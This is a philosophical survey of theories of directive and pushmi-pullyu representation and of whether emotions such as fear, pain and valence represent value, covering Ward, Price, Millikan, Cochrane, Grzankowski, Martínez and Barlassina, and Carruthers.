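The philosopher William Ramsey raised a version of this question in 2007, which he called "the Job Description Challenge". He asked what job a state must do inside a system to count as a representation. He argued that reliably responding to something isn't enough. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but we wouldn't ordinarily say it represents them.

Ramsey's discussion was almost entirely about states that carry information about the world. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) poses Ramsey's challenge for states that shape what a system does. Some of these, such as intentions, are surely representations. Others are what Ward calls triggers, which reliably cause one behavior without representing anything to be done.

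One of Ward's examples of a trigger is a spinal motoneuron, a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle. When it fires, the muscle becomes more likely to contract. Ward denies that the firing represents the command "contract", because we can explain everything the firing does by saying that it causes contraction.

By comparison, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex leads the monkey to grasp things. The same state contributes to grasping when the monkey uses different fingers, starts from different hand positions, or adjusts its grip on a slippery or awkwardly shaped object. Ward argues that it helps to describe this state as representing grasping, because this explains how the monkey gets hold of the object even though the movements required keep changing.

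Ward bases her account on a comparison with vision. We can see that an object has stayed the same size as it moves away, although its image on the retina shrinks. Many philosophers think perceptual states represent because they remain constant in this way while the stimulation varies. Ward holds that directive states represent because they contribute to a constant outcome while the behavior varies. On her account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviors.

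"Specific" means, roughly, that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. States in the cerebellum keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, but they don't represent throwing, since they contribute to almost everything she does. "Could" means that the state need not actually have produced the outcome in different ways. A brain state that has always produced grasping through the same movement still counts if it would have produced grasping with other fingers after an injury.

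### Price's alternative

In *Functions in Mind* (2001), Carolyn Price gave an earlier account of imperative (that is, directive) content. She argued that we should ascribe such content to a state only when doing so helps to explain why a behavior was appropriate. Ward finds at least two ways to read the details of her account.

On the simpler reading, a state has imperative content if its consumer selects movements that serve different functions on different occasions. A person may raise her arm to greet a friend or to keep the sun out of her eyes. The movement has no fixed function, so we have to mention the goal she represented to explain why it was appropriate. But the heart's pumping always has the same function, distributing oxygen and nutrients, and Price thinks it unnatural to describe the heart as telling the blood to deliver them.

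Ward objects that this makes the system's inner workings irrelevant. A bacterium's flagellum, its whip-like tail, moves it toward food on one occasion and away from danger on another. On this view, representations would therefore control the flagellum, however simple the bacterium is inside.

A more demanding reading also requires that several different states can cause the same movement, and that the movement's function depends on which state caused it. Bee dances meet this condition because, depending on the wind, the same flying movements may have the function of taking a bee to different locations, and which location depends on the dance. Ward also thinks that the dance directs, but for nearly the opposite reason, which is that one dance can bring a bee to the same location through different flying movements, depending on the wind.

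The two accounts disagree about an animal whose navigation system only ever guides it back to its birthplace to mate. Since the system's function never varies, Price sees no need for it to represent a goal. Ward thinks it might well represent one, for example if a single state makes the animal swim in water and fly in the air. Ward's view seems better, because it's hard to see why the way an animal finds its birthplace should count as goal-directed only if the same system sometimes takes it elsewhere.

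### How finely to divide behaviors

Ward's account depends on being able to say when two behaviors are different, and she acknowledges that if we divide behaviors finely enough, every trigger becomes a representation. For example, a motoneuron connects to its muscle at many junctions, and the muscle contracts if enough of them release neurotransmitter. We could count each combination of junctions as a different way of producing contraction. Similarly, we could treat a heart beating 80 times a minute as behaving differently from one beating 90 times a minute.

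Ward points out that theories of perception face the same problem. An object seen from a millimeter farther away could count as a new stimulus, and then even the earliest stages of vision would give the same response to different stimuli.

Ward sketches two replies. One is that how we divide behaviors depends on what we are trying to explain. Scientists seldom have reason to care which junctions released the neurotransmitter, so in most contexts the motoneuron counts as having only one way to contract the muscle. Ward admits the drawback that a state would then be a representation only relative to a context of explanation.

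Her other reply is that two behaviors count as different only if the consumer, the system that uses the state, treats them as different. This seems the better option for anyone who shares Millikan's approach, because what a consumer does is a fact about the organism and not about our interests. But Ward concedes that the reply needs more work. To say what the consumer treats as different, we may have to decide how finely to divide its functions, which is much the same problem. The reply might also be circular if we use the consumer's constant responses both to sort behaviors and to establish that a state is decoupled from them.

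### Flexible means and flexible ends

Ward appears to contradict a popular view. Many philosophers who study signals hold that a signal is more directive the more tightly it is connected to behavior, and some have proposed ways to measure this. Papineau's remark about states devoted to specific routines suggests the same view. Ward replies that these philosophers assume that a signal represents something and ask only what kind of content it has. A tight connection is not enough for representation, since the heart is tightly connected to the movement of the blood but does not give it instructions.

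The conflict is smaller than it looks, because behavior can be flexible in its movements, its goal, or both. The bee dance fixes where the bees fly but not the movements they make to get there. The belief about the umbrella doesn't fix a goal either, since it serves whatever the person wants. A state can therefore be tied closely to one outcome but only loosely to the behaviors that produce it. Ward suggests that some teleosemanticists may have had this combination in mind, in which case their view is close to hers.

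Ward's condition concerns purely directive representations, and she explicitly leaves room for PPRs. Applying it to PPRs extends her view, but the extension is natural because a state with no directive content can't be a PPR. On this extension, if the salamander's predator signal can only reduce foraging, and only in one way, then it only triggers behavior. It might still describe the predator, but it wouldn't direct anything. This matches the simpler view that Artiga compared with Millikan's.

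Ward accepts that her condition is revisionary. Neuroscientists often speak of motor commands and goals in parts of the brain that can't produce flexible behavior, and on her account many of these states represent nothing. She considers this an advantage, given how loosely scientists use the word "represent".

### Four tests

None of these philosophers proposes all of the following tests, but together the tests cover what the dispute has shown to matter.

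1. There is a condition on which the success of the response depends. This gives the state its descriptive content. Millikan and Papineau accept the test, and Artiga adopts it for the sake of his argument. Neander and Dretske reject it, because they look to what the producer has the function of detecting.

2. The state has the function of producing the response. Millikan accepts this as what makes a state directive, provided that the function is to guide the consumer toward a result. Artiga argues that every representation passes, which would make the test useless for telling PPRs from the rest. Ward relies on causes and not on functions, though she notes that a teleosemanticist could restate her condition in terms of functions.

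3. The system can't use one component alone. Bauer accepts this test and takes it to follow from Millikan's claim that a PPR isn't a conjunction. Millikan accepts that claim, but she also counts human intentions as probable PPRs, and they appear to fail the test.

4. The state is more than a trigger, because it can bring about one outcome through different behaviors. Ward accepts this for directive representations in general. Price, on the readings above, asks for variation in the function of a behavior instead. Millikan doesn't require flexibility, since she finds the lowest level of PPRs even in chemical messengers in the blood.

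Here is how the examples fare, as far as anyone can tell from the descriptions above:

| State | Success depends on a condition | Function of producing the response | No component usable alone | More than a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motoneuron firing | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salamander's predator signal | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Hen's call | Yes | Yes | Only if chicks can't store the location | Yes, if chicks can reach her in different ways |
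| Belief about the umbrella | Yes | Artiga yes, Millikan probably no | No | No, since it serves no one outcome |
| Intention to see the dentist | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

Organisms that pass the test about components tend to fail the one about triggers, and vice versa. Simple organisms easily pass the first because they can't do much with any signal, but for the same reason their signals tend to be triggers. People can reach their goals in flexible ways, so they pass the second, but they often fail the first because they can reason with almost anything they represent. The best candidates for PPRs are in creatures between these extremes, which can adapt their means to an end but can't think about the facts separately.

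## Emotions as states that register value and press for action

Fear seems to be one of these in-between cases. A frightened animal can run, hide or fight, so its fear doesn't just trigger one fixed response, yet the animal apparently doesn't have to reason from the danger to a response. But philosophers of emotion disagree about whether fear directs anything, or even represents danger.

Suppose Anna is afraid of her neighbor's dog. She may stay afraid even though she believes the dog is harmless, and she may be afraid without running away. The same fear may lead her to back off one day, stand still the next, and pick up a stick the day after. A theory of fear should explain all of this.

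### Fear as a perception of danger

According to perceptualism, Anna's fear presents the dog to her as dangerous, much as her eyesight presents it as brown. Milona's *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion* defines perceptualism as the view that emotional experiences essentially involve representations of value that are felt and are not beliefs. Its defenders include Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring. In Döring's example, the harsh punishment of a toddler seems unjust to someone who is indignant at it, just as a cat seems to be on the mat to someone who sees it there.

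Perceptualism is strongest at explaining fear that persists despite a contrary belief. Suppose Anna fears a dog she knows is harmless. Perceptualists compare her fear to an optical illusion, such as two equal lines that still look unequal to someone who has measured them, so her fear can be mistaken while her beliefs remain consistent. An older theory held that emotions are judgments, which implies that Anna judges the dog to be both dangerous and not dangerous, but fear like hers doesn't feel like contradicting oneself.

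On this view, an emotion need not include any motivation. Milona distinguishes philosophers who think an emotion is only a felt representation of value from those who think it has other parts, perhaps including a tendency to act. Almost all perceptualists belong to the first group. They can easily allow for fear without flight, since someone can perceive a danger without acting on it. They can also explain Anna's different responses by what she wants and what she thinks will work on each occasion.

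They have more trouble explaining why fear so regularly moves people to act when the sight of a brown coat does not. One answer is that Anna already wants to be safe, and her fear indicates where the danger is. But then her fear directs her no more than a belief about an umbrella directs someone who wants to stay dry.

In *The Emotional Mind* (2018), Cochrane reports two objections to the analogy with perception. The first, from the philosopher Michael Brady, is that we ask people to justify their fears but not to justify seeing one line as longer than another. The second is that Anna must see, hear or remember the dog before she can fear it, so her fear works on information she already has. These objections count against the analogy more than against the claim that fear represents danger, because judgments also require justification and draw on earlier information, and they certainly represent.

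### Fear that both describes and directs

Carolyn Price applied Millikan's theory of content to emotions in "Fearing Fluffy" (2006) and a companion article. *Affect without Object* (Price 2006) describes an emotion as an organized pattern of mental and bodily changes that begins with an appraisal. An appraisal has descriptive and directive content, because it represents a kind of situation as one to seek or to avoid. If Anna fears a dog, her fear would describe the dog as a threat and direct her to avoid it.

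For Price, a state has directive content if it starts a process that selects a response in order to bring about some outcome, which is the state's goal. Fear can lead someone to flee, cower or lash out, all of which are ways of avoiding a threat. It also takes priority over other motives, draws attention to the threatening features of the situation, and brings similar occasions to mind, which helps the person choose a response. The signal behind the eyeblink, by contrast, sets off one fixed response, so Price sees no need to suppose that it does more than indicate an approaching object.

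This explains how one fear can lead to several behaviors, because the goal stays the same while the means change. It also explains fear without flight. Standing still may be a good way to avoid a bite, and if Anna does nothing useful, her fear still has directive content, which goes unsatisfied. Price contrasts fear with an apprehensive mood, which doesn't motivate any particular action but makes people quicker to become afraid. She takes no position on whether appraisals are judgments or some other kind of state, so this account doesn't settle why fear can survive a contrary belief.

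Price's appraisals are difficult to treat as PPRs because Price describes the process that selects a response as inferential, whereas Millikan introduced PPRs to explain how animals act without inference. A state can have descriptive and directive components that are separable. If Anna can use the information that the dog is dangerous to plan a child's walk to school, with no inclination to avoid the dog herself, she is using the descriptive component alone, and her fear fails Bauer's test.

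Sheredos (2009), in *Motivating Emotional Content*, argues for a tighter unity, against the common view that emotions only describe and a separate desire supplies the motivation. On the standard account of action, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, Anna crosses the street because she wants to avoid the dog and believes that crossing will achieve this. Sheredos accepts that some emotional actions fit this account, but argues that it fails for what he calls irruptive emotional behaviors, which people do not reach by deliberating. Jumping back from a fence when a dog barks behind it is presumably one. He concludes that the emotion's own content is directive, so fear represents both how things are and how to deal with them.

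A fast response doesn't by itself show that an emotion directs behavior. If Anna jumps back before she has had time to form a plan, that is some evidence that she didn't consult her desires in a separate step. But Ward's triggers also cause behavior without deliberation, and they don't direct it.

Sheredos compares his view with a proposal in ethics. In 1986 the philosopher J. E. J. Altham introduced the word "besire" for a state that is a belief and a desire at once. An obvious objection is that a single state can't be both, because beliefs and desires should respond differently to the same evidence. When someone learns that it isn't raining, a belief that it is raining should disappear, but a desire for rain can remain.

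This objection is weak against a two-sided view of fear, because what fear describes differs from what it directs. Anna's fear describes the dog as dangerous and directs her to avoid it. The whole state should go away if she gets evidence that the dog is harmless, but not if she gets evidence that she hasn't yet avoided it.

Hufendiek, in *Embodied Emotions* (2016), calls emotions embodied, action-oriented representations. According to Cochrane, she thinks an emotion combines information about a situation with information about the body's response to it, and so represents an affordance. Anna's fear would represent the dog as something to get away from. One reason to prefer such a view is that infants seem to have emotions long before they can reason with concepts. Davidson analyzed pride as a conclusion that one is praiseworthy, inferred from having some praiseworthy property. Hufendiek cites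 a mother's description of her eight-month-old son, who crawls across the room, pulls himself up on his toy box, bangs on it and turns around with a big smile.

Hufendiek describes emotions as skillful but often heavy-handed responses shaped by both evolution and culture. Emotions can conflict with a person's goals because they may respond to norms the person does not endorse. Anna's fear might respond to a rule that any growling dog is a threat, whatever she believes about this one. If fear is a kind of skill, it could also produce different movements in different situations, or inhibit movement.

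### Cochrane's feedback loops

Cochrane thinks it is not enough to say that emotions combine a representation with a response. A theory should also explain how the two are connected. In *Precis of The Emotional Mind*, he starts from success semantics, the view that a mental state represents whatever makes actions based on it successful. Sitting down in a chair normally requires both a perception of the chair and a desire to sit. It seems unlikely that perceptions and desires evolved at the same moment, so Cochrane proposes that the earliest mental states did both jobs. He calls them valent representations, where "valent" means positive or negative. A creature X valently represents Y if and only if:

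1. X is a living creature.
2. Y is a type of object or property.
3. A sign of Y raises or lowers activity in a detector inside X.
4. The detector's activity triggers a specific response, which is physically distinct from the detector.
5. The response can reduce Y's present capacity to set off that response through the detector.

Condition 5 makes this a negative feedback loop. When a simple creature gets too close to something hot, its heat detector becomes more active and makes it back away. Backing away cools the creature, so the detector's activity falls and the movement stops. With food, a shortage rather than an excess activates the detector, which starts a search that stops when the creature eats.

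In both loops, one state detects a condition and triggers a response to it, with no other representation in between. Cochrane names Millikan's PPRs as a precedent. He adds that the creature represents heat in a negative manner by acting to reduce it, and need not represent heat as bad.

Fear requires a second detector, which activates when signs of harm increase. If a dog's growl gets louder, this detector can set off avoidance before the dog is close enough to trigger the basic loop. Cochrane thinks every emotion involves a contrast between the present situation and another one. Fear concerns an approaching harm, regret concerns a bad thing that might not have happened, and jealousy concerns a good thing that someone else is getting.

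Anna can believe the dog is harmless and still fear it, because no belief has to come between detection and response. Cochrane treats reasoning as a later layer of control that can overrule the earlier ones but doesn't always. He also points out that a response has several stages. Anna's heart and breathing speed up before her legs move, and she can suppress the rest of the response while still being afraid.

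To explain how one emotion can lead to several behaviors, Cochrane allows a detector to trigger more than one response. He also adds a layer that estimates whether the body can cope. After a loss, a person becomes angry if they feel able to get the thing back and sad if they don't. In this model, Anna might pick up a stick only if she thinks she can hold the dog off.

Cochrane also proposes an equation for the intensity of pain and pleasure:

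intensity = strength of the response × degree to which the harm or benefit is present

The intensity is the harm multiplied by the response, both as the creature detects them. On a scale from 0 to 1, a response of 0.5 to a harm of 0.8 gives an intensity of 0.4. If the response is 0, the intensity is 0 however great the harm, so a person who detected a harm but had no response to it should feel nothing unpleasant. Cochrane presents this bold prediction as something for experiments to confirm.

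On Ward's account, the basic loop doesn't clearly direct anything, because it keeps the creature's temperature steady through only one movement. On Cochrane's account, emotions have more ways to reach an outcome because they have more layers between detection and response. But those layers also represent things, so the more of them an emotion needs, the less it resembles a state that produces action without any other representation in between.

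Cochrane was looking for a state that combines representation, action and evaluation, and he defined one that has all three. In *Valent Representation*, Hatzimoysis (2024) worries that this definition fits its purpose too well. The idea therefore needs independent support, which Hatzimoysis thinks must come from pushmi-pullyu representations (PPRs), but he argues that these are common only in very simple organisms.

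One of his examples is the wild lima bean. When a herbivore attacks the plant, its leaves release a chemical into the air, and leaves that receive the chemical put out sugar. The sugar attracts ants, which defend the plant. Another example is a clam that burrows deeper when it detects traces of crabs feeding on other clams, and comes back up when the traces fade.

More complex animals seem different. Hatzimoysis reports research on paper wasps, canyon wrens and prairie dogs, among others, in which animals check whether a signal is true, or keep the information it carries while rejecting what it directs them to do. He argues that they couldn't do this unless the descriptive and directive contents were distinct from the start. He takes much of this evidence from Bauer's paper, and says he is not an expert in the biology.

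This is a serious objection to treating human fear as a PPR. It is less of a problem for Cochrane's account of how minds evolved, in which representation, agency and evaluation begin as one and gradually separate. But Cochrane also holds that emotions are valent representations, so he needs the undivided structure to persist in animals that can separate description from direction. He argues that automatic responses to representational content are plausible in *Replies to Hatzimoysis, Hufendiek and Sievers, Majeed, Gerrans, and Whiting* (2024).

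Klein, in a review also titled *The Emotional Mind*, raises different problems. When a person's blood pressure falls, the body releases the hormone aldosterone, the kidneys retain more sodium, and blood pressure rises again. This appears to meet Cochrane's conditions, but it seems a stretch to say that aldosterone represents blood pressure. Klein also mentions a worm that searches at random when hungry. The search works well enough, but at any moment it is as likely to take the worm away from a particular piece of food as toward it, so the behavior is hard to classify as approach or avoidance.

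Requiring X to be alive would immediately rule out a language model. But Klein reports that Cochrane allows for artificial systems with some analogue of being alive, and Klein thinks the better requirement is that the loops work together to maintain the system.

### Danger in the attitude

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni agree with perceptualists that fear is an experience of danger, but deny that danger is part of what fear represents. Milona explains their view by comparing fear with belief. A person can believe that the gate is locked or merely suppose it. The content is the same in both cases, but believing it means taking it to be true. Truth belongs to the attitude of believing, so the believer need not also represent the content as true. Similarly, Anna's fear represents only the dog, and fearing it is a way of taking it as dangerous.

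Deonna and Teroni explain this attitude in terms of readiness to act. To fear a dog is to experience one's body as prepared to forestall its impact, whether by flight, a preventive attack or keeping still. If Anna is afraid but doesn't flee, she either hasn't acted on this readiness or has acted on it in another way. Her fear can persist despite her contrary belief because a bodily readiness is not a judgment. The fear is correct if and only if the dog is dangerous. If the dog isn't dangerous, her fear is incorrect, even though nothing in its content is false.

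Flight, attack and immobility have little in common as movements, but each would forestall the dog's impact, and forestalling it looks very much like a goal. If Anna's readiness has the function of achieving that goal, it would probably have directive content on Millikan's theory. An attitude theorist could accept this and still deny that fear has evaluative content.

Deonna and Teroni think that ordinary ways of talking support their view. We naturally contrast fear with anger as we contrast believing with desiring, not as we contrast two beliefs. Milona replies that we could equally well compare fear and anger to seeing and hearing. When a person perceives a brown dog barking, she experiences one thing as both brown and barking, although she can't see the bark or hear the color. Jeff Speaks takes such cases to suggest that perceiving is a single attitude whose contents include colors and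 sounds. Fear and anger might likewise be one attitude with different contents, namely danger and offensiveness.

### What the claim to represent value must explain

In *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones argue that anyone who says emotions represent value must show what this explains. They give the example of bacteria containing tiny magnetic structures that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer the bacteria down to the oxygen-poor water they need. We can explain the bacteria's movements completely by how the field turns them and how their tails drive them forward, without adding that the structures represent the direction of safe water.

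Someone who thinks Anna's fear represents danger must therefore show that it involves an internal vehicle for that content, and that the vehicle can be accurate or inaccurate regardless of how anyone interprets it. They must also show that the content is danger rather than something simpler, such as growling. The fact that fear can be appropriate or inappropriate doesn't show that it represents danger, since salivation is appropriate when there is food in the mouth but doesn't represent food.

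Schroeter and colleagues think the case that vision represents is stronger than the case that emotion does. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, they argue that the visual system constructs a model of stable properties, such as size and shape, from constantly changing light. Smell can guide an animal to food more simply, since the animal only has to move toward the stronger scent. Schroeter and colleagues doubt that emotional appraisals construct anything comparable to the visual system's model. The case that emotions represent would be stronger if Anna's fear stayed the same across a growl, bared teeth and a warning from her neighbor, but faded when the growling dog was behind a strong fence. Even then, we would need to know that her fear, rather than her beliefs, was tracking the danger.

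They also criticize Price's use of Millikan's theory, on which fear represents a threat to survival because fear was useful for avoiding such threats. Suppose a child chooses ice cream over broccoli. Nutrients may explain why evolution favored a taste for sweet things, but the child chooses ice cream because it is sweet. If she perceived nutrients and wanted them, we would expect her to reject artificially sweetened food. Similarly, danger may explain why fear evolved even if Anna's fear does not represent danger.

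A follower of Millikan can reply that her theory was meant to explain why such states exist and what counts as success for them. That is a fair reply, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants the content "danger" to explain what Anna does today. Schroeter and colleagues claim that nobody has yet shown that emotions represent value, though they don't claim to have disproved it.

Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, thinks that experiments could help to settle the matter. He first asks whether perceptualists and attitude theorists really disagree. Applied to Anna, their analyses of fearing the dog are:

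- Attitude view: Anna represents-as-dangerous the dog.
- Content view: Anna represents that the dog is dangerous.

The attitude view and the content view could be two notations for the same thing, and Grzankowski argues that the usual arguments don't decide between them. One argument for the attitude view is that a man who wants cake gets what he wants when he gets the cake, whether or not it is good for him, so goodness is not part of what he wants. A content theorist can agree and add that wanting the cake consists in representing having it as good. Similarly, Anna fears the dog, not *that* it is dangerous, but her fear may consist in representing it as dangerous.

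The main argument for the content view is that fear can be right or wrong about the dog, so it must represent the dog as being some way. This conclusion also needs more support, because taking an umbrella on a rainy day is appropriate even though the act doesn't represent anything as prudent.

Grzankowski argues that there is a real difference between states that represent something and states that don't, and that it concerns what other processes can use. In his first example, a gear in a watch moves with the minute hand, was designed to do so, and can malfunction by coming loose, but it doesn't represent where the hand is. In his second, a desert ant keeps a running total of its distance and direction from its nest. If an experimenter moves the ant, it runs to where the nest should be, fails to find it, and searches in widening loops until it does. The nest can't be guiding the search, since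 the ant isn't there. The ant seems to have an internal stand-in for home, which it can use to check whether it has arrived.

If the content view is right, there should be stand-ins for values too, and different processes should be able to use them even without any particular stimulus or behavior. On the attitude view, fear of a dog is a way of processing a representation of the dog, and it involves no stored representation of danger that other processes could use. Grzankowski doesn't predict which view will prove right or describe an experiment on emotion that would decide between them. He points to research on memory and word recognition as models, such as the finding that people recognize "nurse" faster after reading "doctor".

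One complication for such an experiment is that Anna's fear may cause her to believe that the dog is dangerous, and her later planning may use that belief. Experimenters would need to find the fear itself and trace which processes use it, which is easier to attempt with emotion vectors in a language model than with fear in a brain.

Grzankowski's test is also in tension with the idea that fear is a PPR. The clearest evidence that fear represents danger would be other processes using this information when there is no pressure to avoid anything. By Bauer's test, the same evidence would show that fear's descriptive side can work without its directive side, and so that fear is not a single undivided representation.

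## Whether directing behavior gives a state its evaluative content

Schroeter and colleagues asked why we should think Anna's fear represents danger rather than something simpler, such as growling. One answer is that her fear makes her do things that are worth doing only when there is danger. If that answer works, it should apply to any state that directs behavior, including states much simpler than fear.

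### The thesis and the argument for it

The thesis is that a state represents something as bad, not merely as having certain features, because its function is to produce a response that suits bad things. A response suits bad things if it normally benefits the animal only when something bad is present. A parallel thesis would cover good things, such as food.

"Bad" here means bad for the animal, and what is bad for it must not depend on how it responds. If "bad" meant "whatever the animal avoids", avoiding something harmless could never be a mistake. "Bad" also has no moral force here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of teleosemantics treat facts about functions as descriptive, so these facts don't imply anything about what ought to happen. The thesis could at most explain how an animal represents something as harmful to it, not how it represents something as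 wrong.

The strongest argument for the thesis comes from consumer-based teleosemantics. Artiga's salamander, which forages less when it smells a predator, may be in any of four situations:

| | Predator nearby | No predator nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Odor present | Foraging less helps | Foraging less wastes a chance to eat |
| Odor absent | Foraging less would help | Foraging less would waste a chance to eat |

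Whether foraging less benefits the salamander depends entirely on whether there is a predator. Once that is known, the odor makes no further difference. The response therefore picks out the threat, even though the salamander's detector reacts to the odor.

An animal that hunts snakes could have exactly the same odor detector. Its signal would lead it toward the snake, which would benefit the animal only if there was something to eat. Both animals detect the same odor, but one registers a threat and the other a meal, and this seems to be because they use the signal differently. Artiga used the same idea to work out what the beavers' tail slap means.

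However, the argument has a gap between "predator" and "danger". Artiga says that the salamander's signal represents a predator, and a predator is a kind of animal. "There is a predator nearby" isn't obviously evaluative, any more than "there is a snake" is. To close the gap, a defender of the thesis has to show that the response picks out what is bad about the predator, and not just the predator.

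### Rude

Millikan applies a similar idea to language at the end of her 1995 paper. Her examples include "rude", "glorious" and "graceful", which express what philosophers call thick concepts. These words seem to describe a thing and prescribe an attitude toward it at the same time.

Philosophers traditionally define a secondary quality as a power to produce sensations in a perceiver. Millikan suggests that some things also have the power to produce attitudes, and she calls this power an attitudinal secondary quality. Interrupting a speaker and pushing into a queue don't look alike, but both tend to make people disapprove.

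On her proposal, the function of "rude" is to make the hearer take this attitude toward an act. Hearers keep responding this way only because they would often have the same attitude if they saw the act themselves. If people were regularly told that a remark was rude and then found it pleasant, the word would lose its effect on them. The word therefore works normally only when the act has the power to produce the attitude in a community that includes both speaker and hearer, and the word describes this power. It does so because its function is to produce the attitude, so its directive function explains its descriptive content, as the thesis requires.

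"Rude" also differs from the salamander's signal. A snake is bad for a salamander however the salamander reacts, but on Millikan's proposal an act is rude, relative to a community, because the community is disposed to disapprove of it. A single speaker can be mistaken about whether an act is rude, but it's hard to see how the whole community could be. This seems right for "rude" but much less so for "cruel".

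Millikan offers all this as speculation. She isn't sure how her theory should treat attitudes, and she claims only that sentences containing these words are "close kin" to PPRs.

### Pain as a command

Imperativists agree that some states direct behavior but deny that these states need to describe anything as bad. On their view, pain has the content of a command.

*Imperativism*, Colin Klein's summary of his 2015 book *What the Body Commands*, defends the purest version of this view. On Klein's account, the content of a dull ache in the ankle is something like "Don't put weight on me!", and the ache carries no further information about its cause. The general form is "Keep B from E (with priority P)!", where B is a body part, E is a type of action and P is the urgency. This explains why pain in a missing limb seems wrong in some way without being false. Like the order "Close the door!" in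 a room with no door, the pain presupposes something untrue but doesn't assert it.

Other imperativists disagree about what the command concerns. In *Imperative Transparency*, Martínez (2021) argues that the unpleasantness of pain is a command to deal with a threat to the body, roughly "See to it that this damage does not exist!" In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019) think the command concerns the experience itself, so that an unpleasant experience has the content "Less of me!" They point out that people in pain want to be rid of the pain, not only the damage. They also describe a depressed woman who spends the day in bed. She wants to stop feeling miserable, but her misery doesn't move her to change anything around her.

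Martínez replies that taking a painkiller is like silencing a messenger who keeps repeating old news. He adds that a pain that made animals get rid of it would be adaptive only if it also led them to protect their bodies, in which case its content would include a command about the body.

That last argument closely resembles the one about the salamander, because both go beyond a state's immediate effect to whatever makes that effect worth having. Martínez uses this method only to determine what pain commands. But dealing with damage normally helps only if there is damage, so on Millikan's theory pain would also describe damage, and imperativists need a reason to hold that it only commands.

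In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) discuss valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state, and propose a test for whether a state's content is directive, descriptive or both. A state has only directive content if it carries more information about behavior than about the world, and only descriptive content if the reverse is true. If it carries equal amounts, it is a pushmi-pullyu representation (PPR), which has both kinds of content. They offer this test as a reliable but fallible guide.

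Their main evidence about valence is a 1976 experiment by Mower on temperature. Warmth feels pleasant when the body is too cold and unpleasant when it is too hot, so one can infer almost nothing about the temperature of the body or its surroundings from a rating of pleasantness. But unpleasant warmth is a good sign that the person will try to cool down. They conclude that valence has directive but not descriptive content.

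An evaluativist, who holds that valence represents things as good or bad, can reply that the rating does carry information about whether this combination of temperatures is good for the body. Martínez and Barlassina answer that "cold body and warm surroundings, or hot body and cool surroundings" is a disjunction of unrelated properties, and that explanations should avoid such disjunctions. This answer is weak because both combinations bring the body back toward its normal temperature. That is a single condition, and exactly the kind that consumer-based teleosemantics would pick out.

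Martínez and Barlassina also say they know of no explicit theory of what gives a state evaluative content. This is a fair challenge, and the thesis is at least an outline of such a theory.

### Value without a command

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends evaluativism. He argues that valence carries information about adaptive value (what helps or harms an organism's fitness) and that it has its role in learning and decisions because it carries this information. If so, valence would represent adaptive value on any plausible teleosemantic theory, and imperativists would have to accept that valence is at least a pushmi-pullyu representation.

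Carruthers also argues that valence needs no directive content. When someone meets a grizzly bear, an appraisal, a fast and often automatic assessment of the situation, causes an urge to run or freeze. The same appraisal separately causes an unpleasant feeling, which affects what the person decides to do. *Pleasure and Desire* draws the same distinction between an urge, which leads to action unless something inhibits it, and valence, which influences decisions. Carruthers adds that valence depends on brain areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and not on the areas that plan movement. Martínez and Barlassina reply that "Less of this!" isn't an instruction to make any particular movement, so we shouldn't expect to find it in the movement-planning areas.

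Carruthers accepts only part of the thesis. He agrees that valence has evaluative content partly because of how other processes use it, but he denies that valence directs behavior. If he is right, a state can get evaluative content from any process that uses it and whose success depends on value, and directing behavior is only one way for a state to be used like this. The salamander argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows that the response matters, but a signal could affect the response by informing a choice rather than by directing behavior.

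### Letting the cause fix the content

Producer-based theories such as Neander's and Dretske's reject the argument at an earlier point, because they don't use the consumer's response to determine content. On Neander's theory, as Collier states it in *Seeing Past Causes*, a simple state represents a feature if and only if it has the function of being caused by that feature.

On a theory like Neander's, the salamander's signal might represent an odor or perhaps a snake, since both help cause it. It is much less likely to represent danger. A snake gives off the same odor whether it is hungry or has just eaten, so the danger doesn't seem to help cause the signal.

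Some related theories allow evaluative content more easily. Collier contrasts Neander's view with one on which a state represents whatever it has the function of covarying with. A signal could covary with danger even if the danger as such doesn't cause it. Withrington combines the two approaches to animal signals, requiring that what a signal represents both benefits the receiver's response and helps cause the signal. If we extend this to the salamander, a snake meets both conditions, because it makes hiding worthwhile and gives off the odor. Its dangerousness clearly meets only the first. On this combined theory, the salamander's state would therefore represent the snake rather than just the odor, but probably not the danger.

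### When one response answers different evaluations

People back away from a cliff because it is dangerous, from rotten meat because it is disgusting, and from a private conversation because staying would be intrusive. If backing away determined the content of these evaluations, all three would have the same content.

The best reply is to describe the responses in more detail. On Papineau's account, the vervets' three alarm calls differ in meaning because the monkeys respond to each in a different way. If they ran for the same bush whatever the call, all three calls might mean only "predator". Fear and disgust can both make an animal back away, but their other effects differ. Carruthers notes that they come with different facial expressions, and that an animal that has been sick after a meal may refuse that food for weeks. Refusing food is an appropriate response to poison but not to a danger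 such as a cliff.

This reply works as long as the evaluations call for different responses in some situations. A creature whose only defense was to back away could represent things only as bad to be near, not as dangerous or disgusting. That seems right for a simple creature. It's harder to accept for people, who can think one act unjust and another unkind while responding to both with the same disapproval. The difference between these judgments seems to come from what else people believe about justice and kindness, not from what they do.

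### When one evaluation leads to different responses

The opposite problem is that the grizzly bear is dangerous whether the person runs or freezes. Carruthers also mentions people who can't help looking at a gruesome accident *because* it is horrible. If "bad" were the content that suits avoidance, they should look away.

Price and Ward would probably say that running and freezing are different means to the same goal. This reply works quite well for the bear example, but not for the accident, where the onlookers may not be trying to achieve anything.

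Valence offers a more general reply. In models of decision-making, valence puts very different options on one scale, and the person chooses the option that scores highest. Martínez and Barlassina give this example, in which someone imagines taking an apple or a glass of water:

| | Hungry, not thirsty | Thirsty, not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the apple | +5 | −1 |
| Take the water | +1 | +10 |

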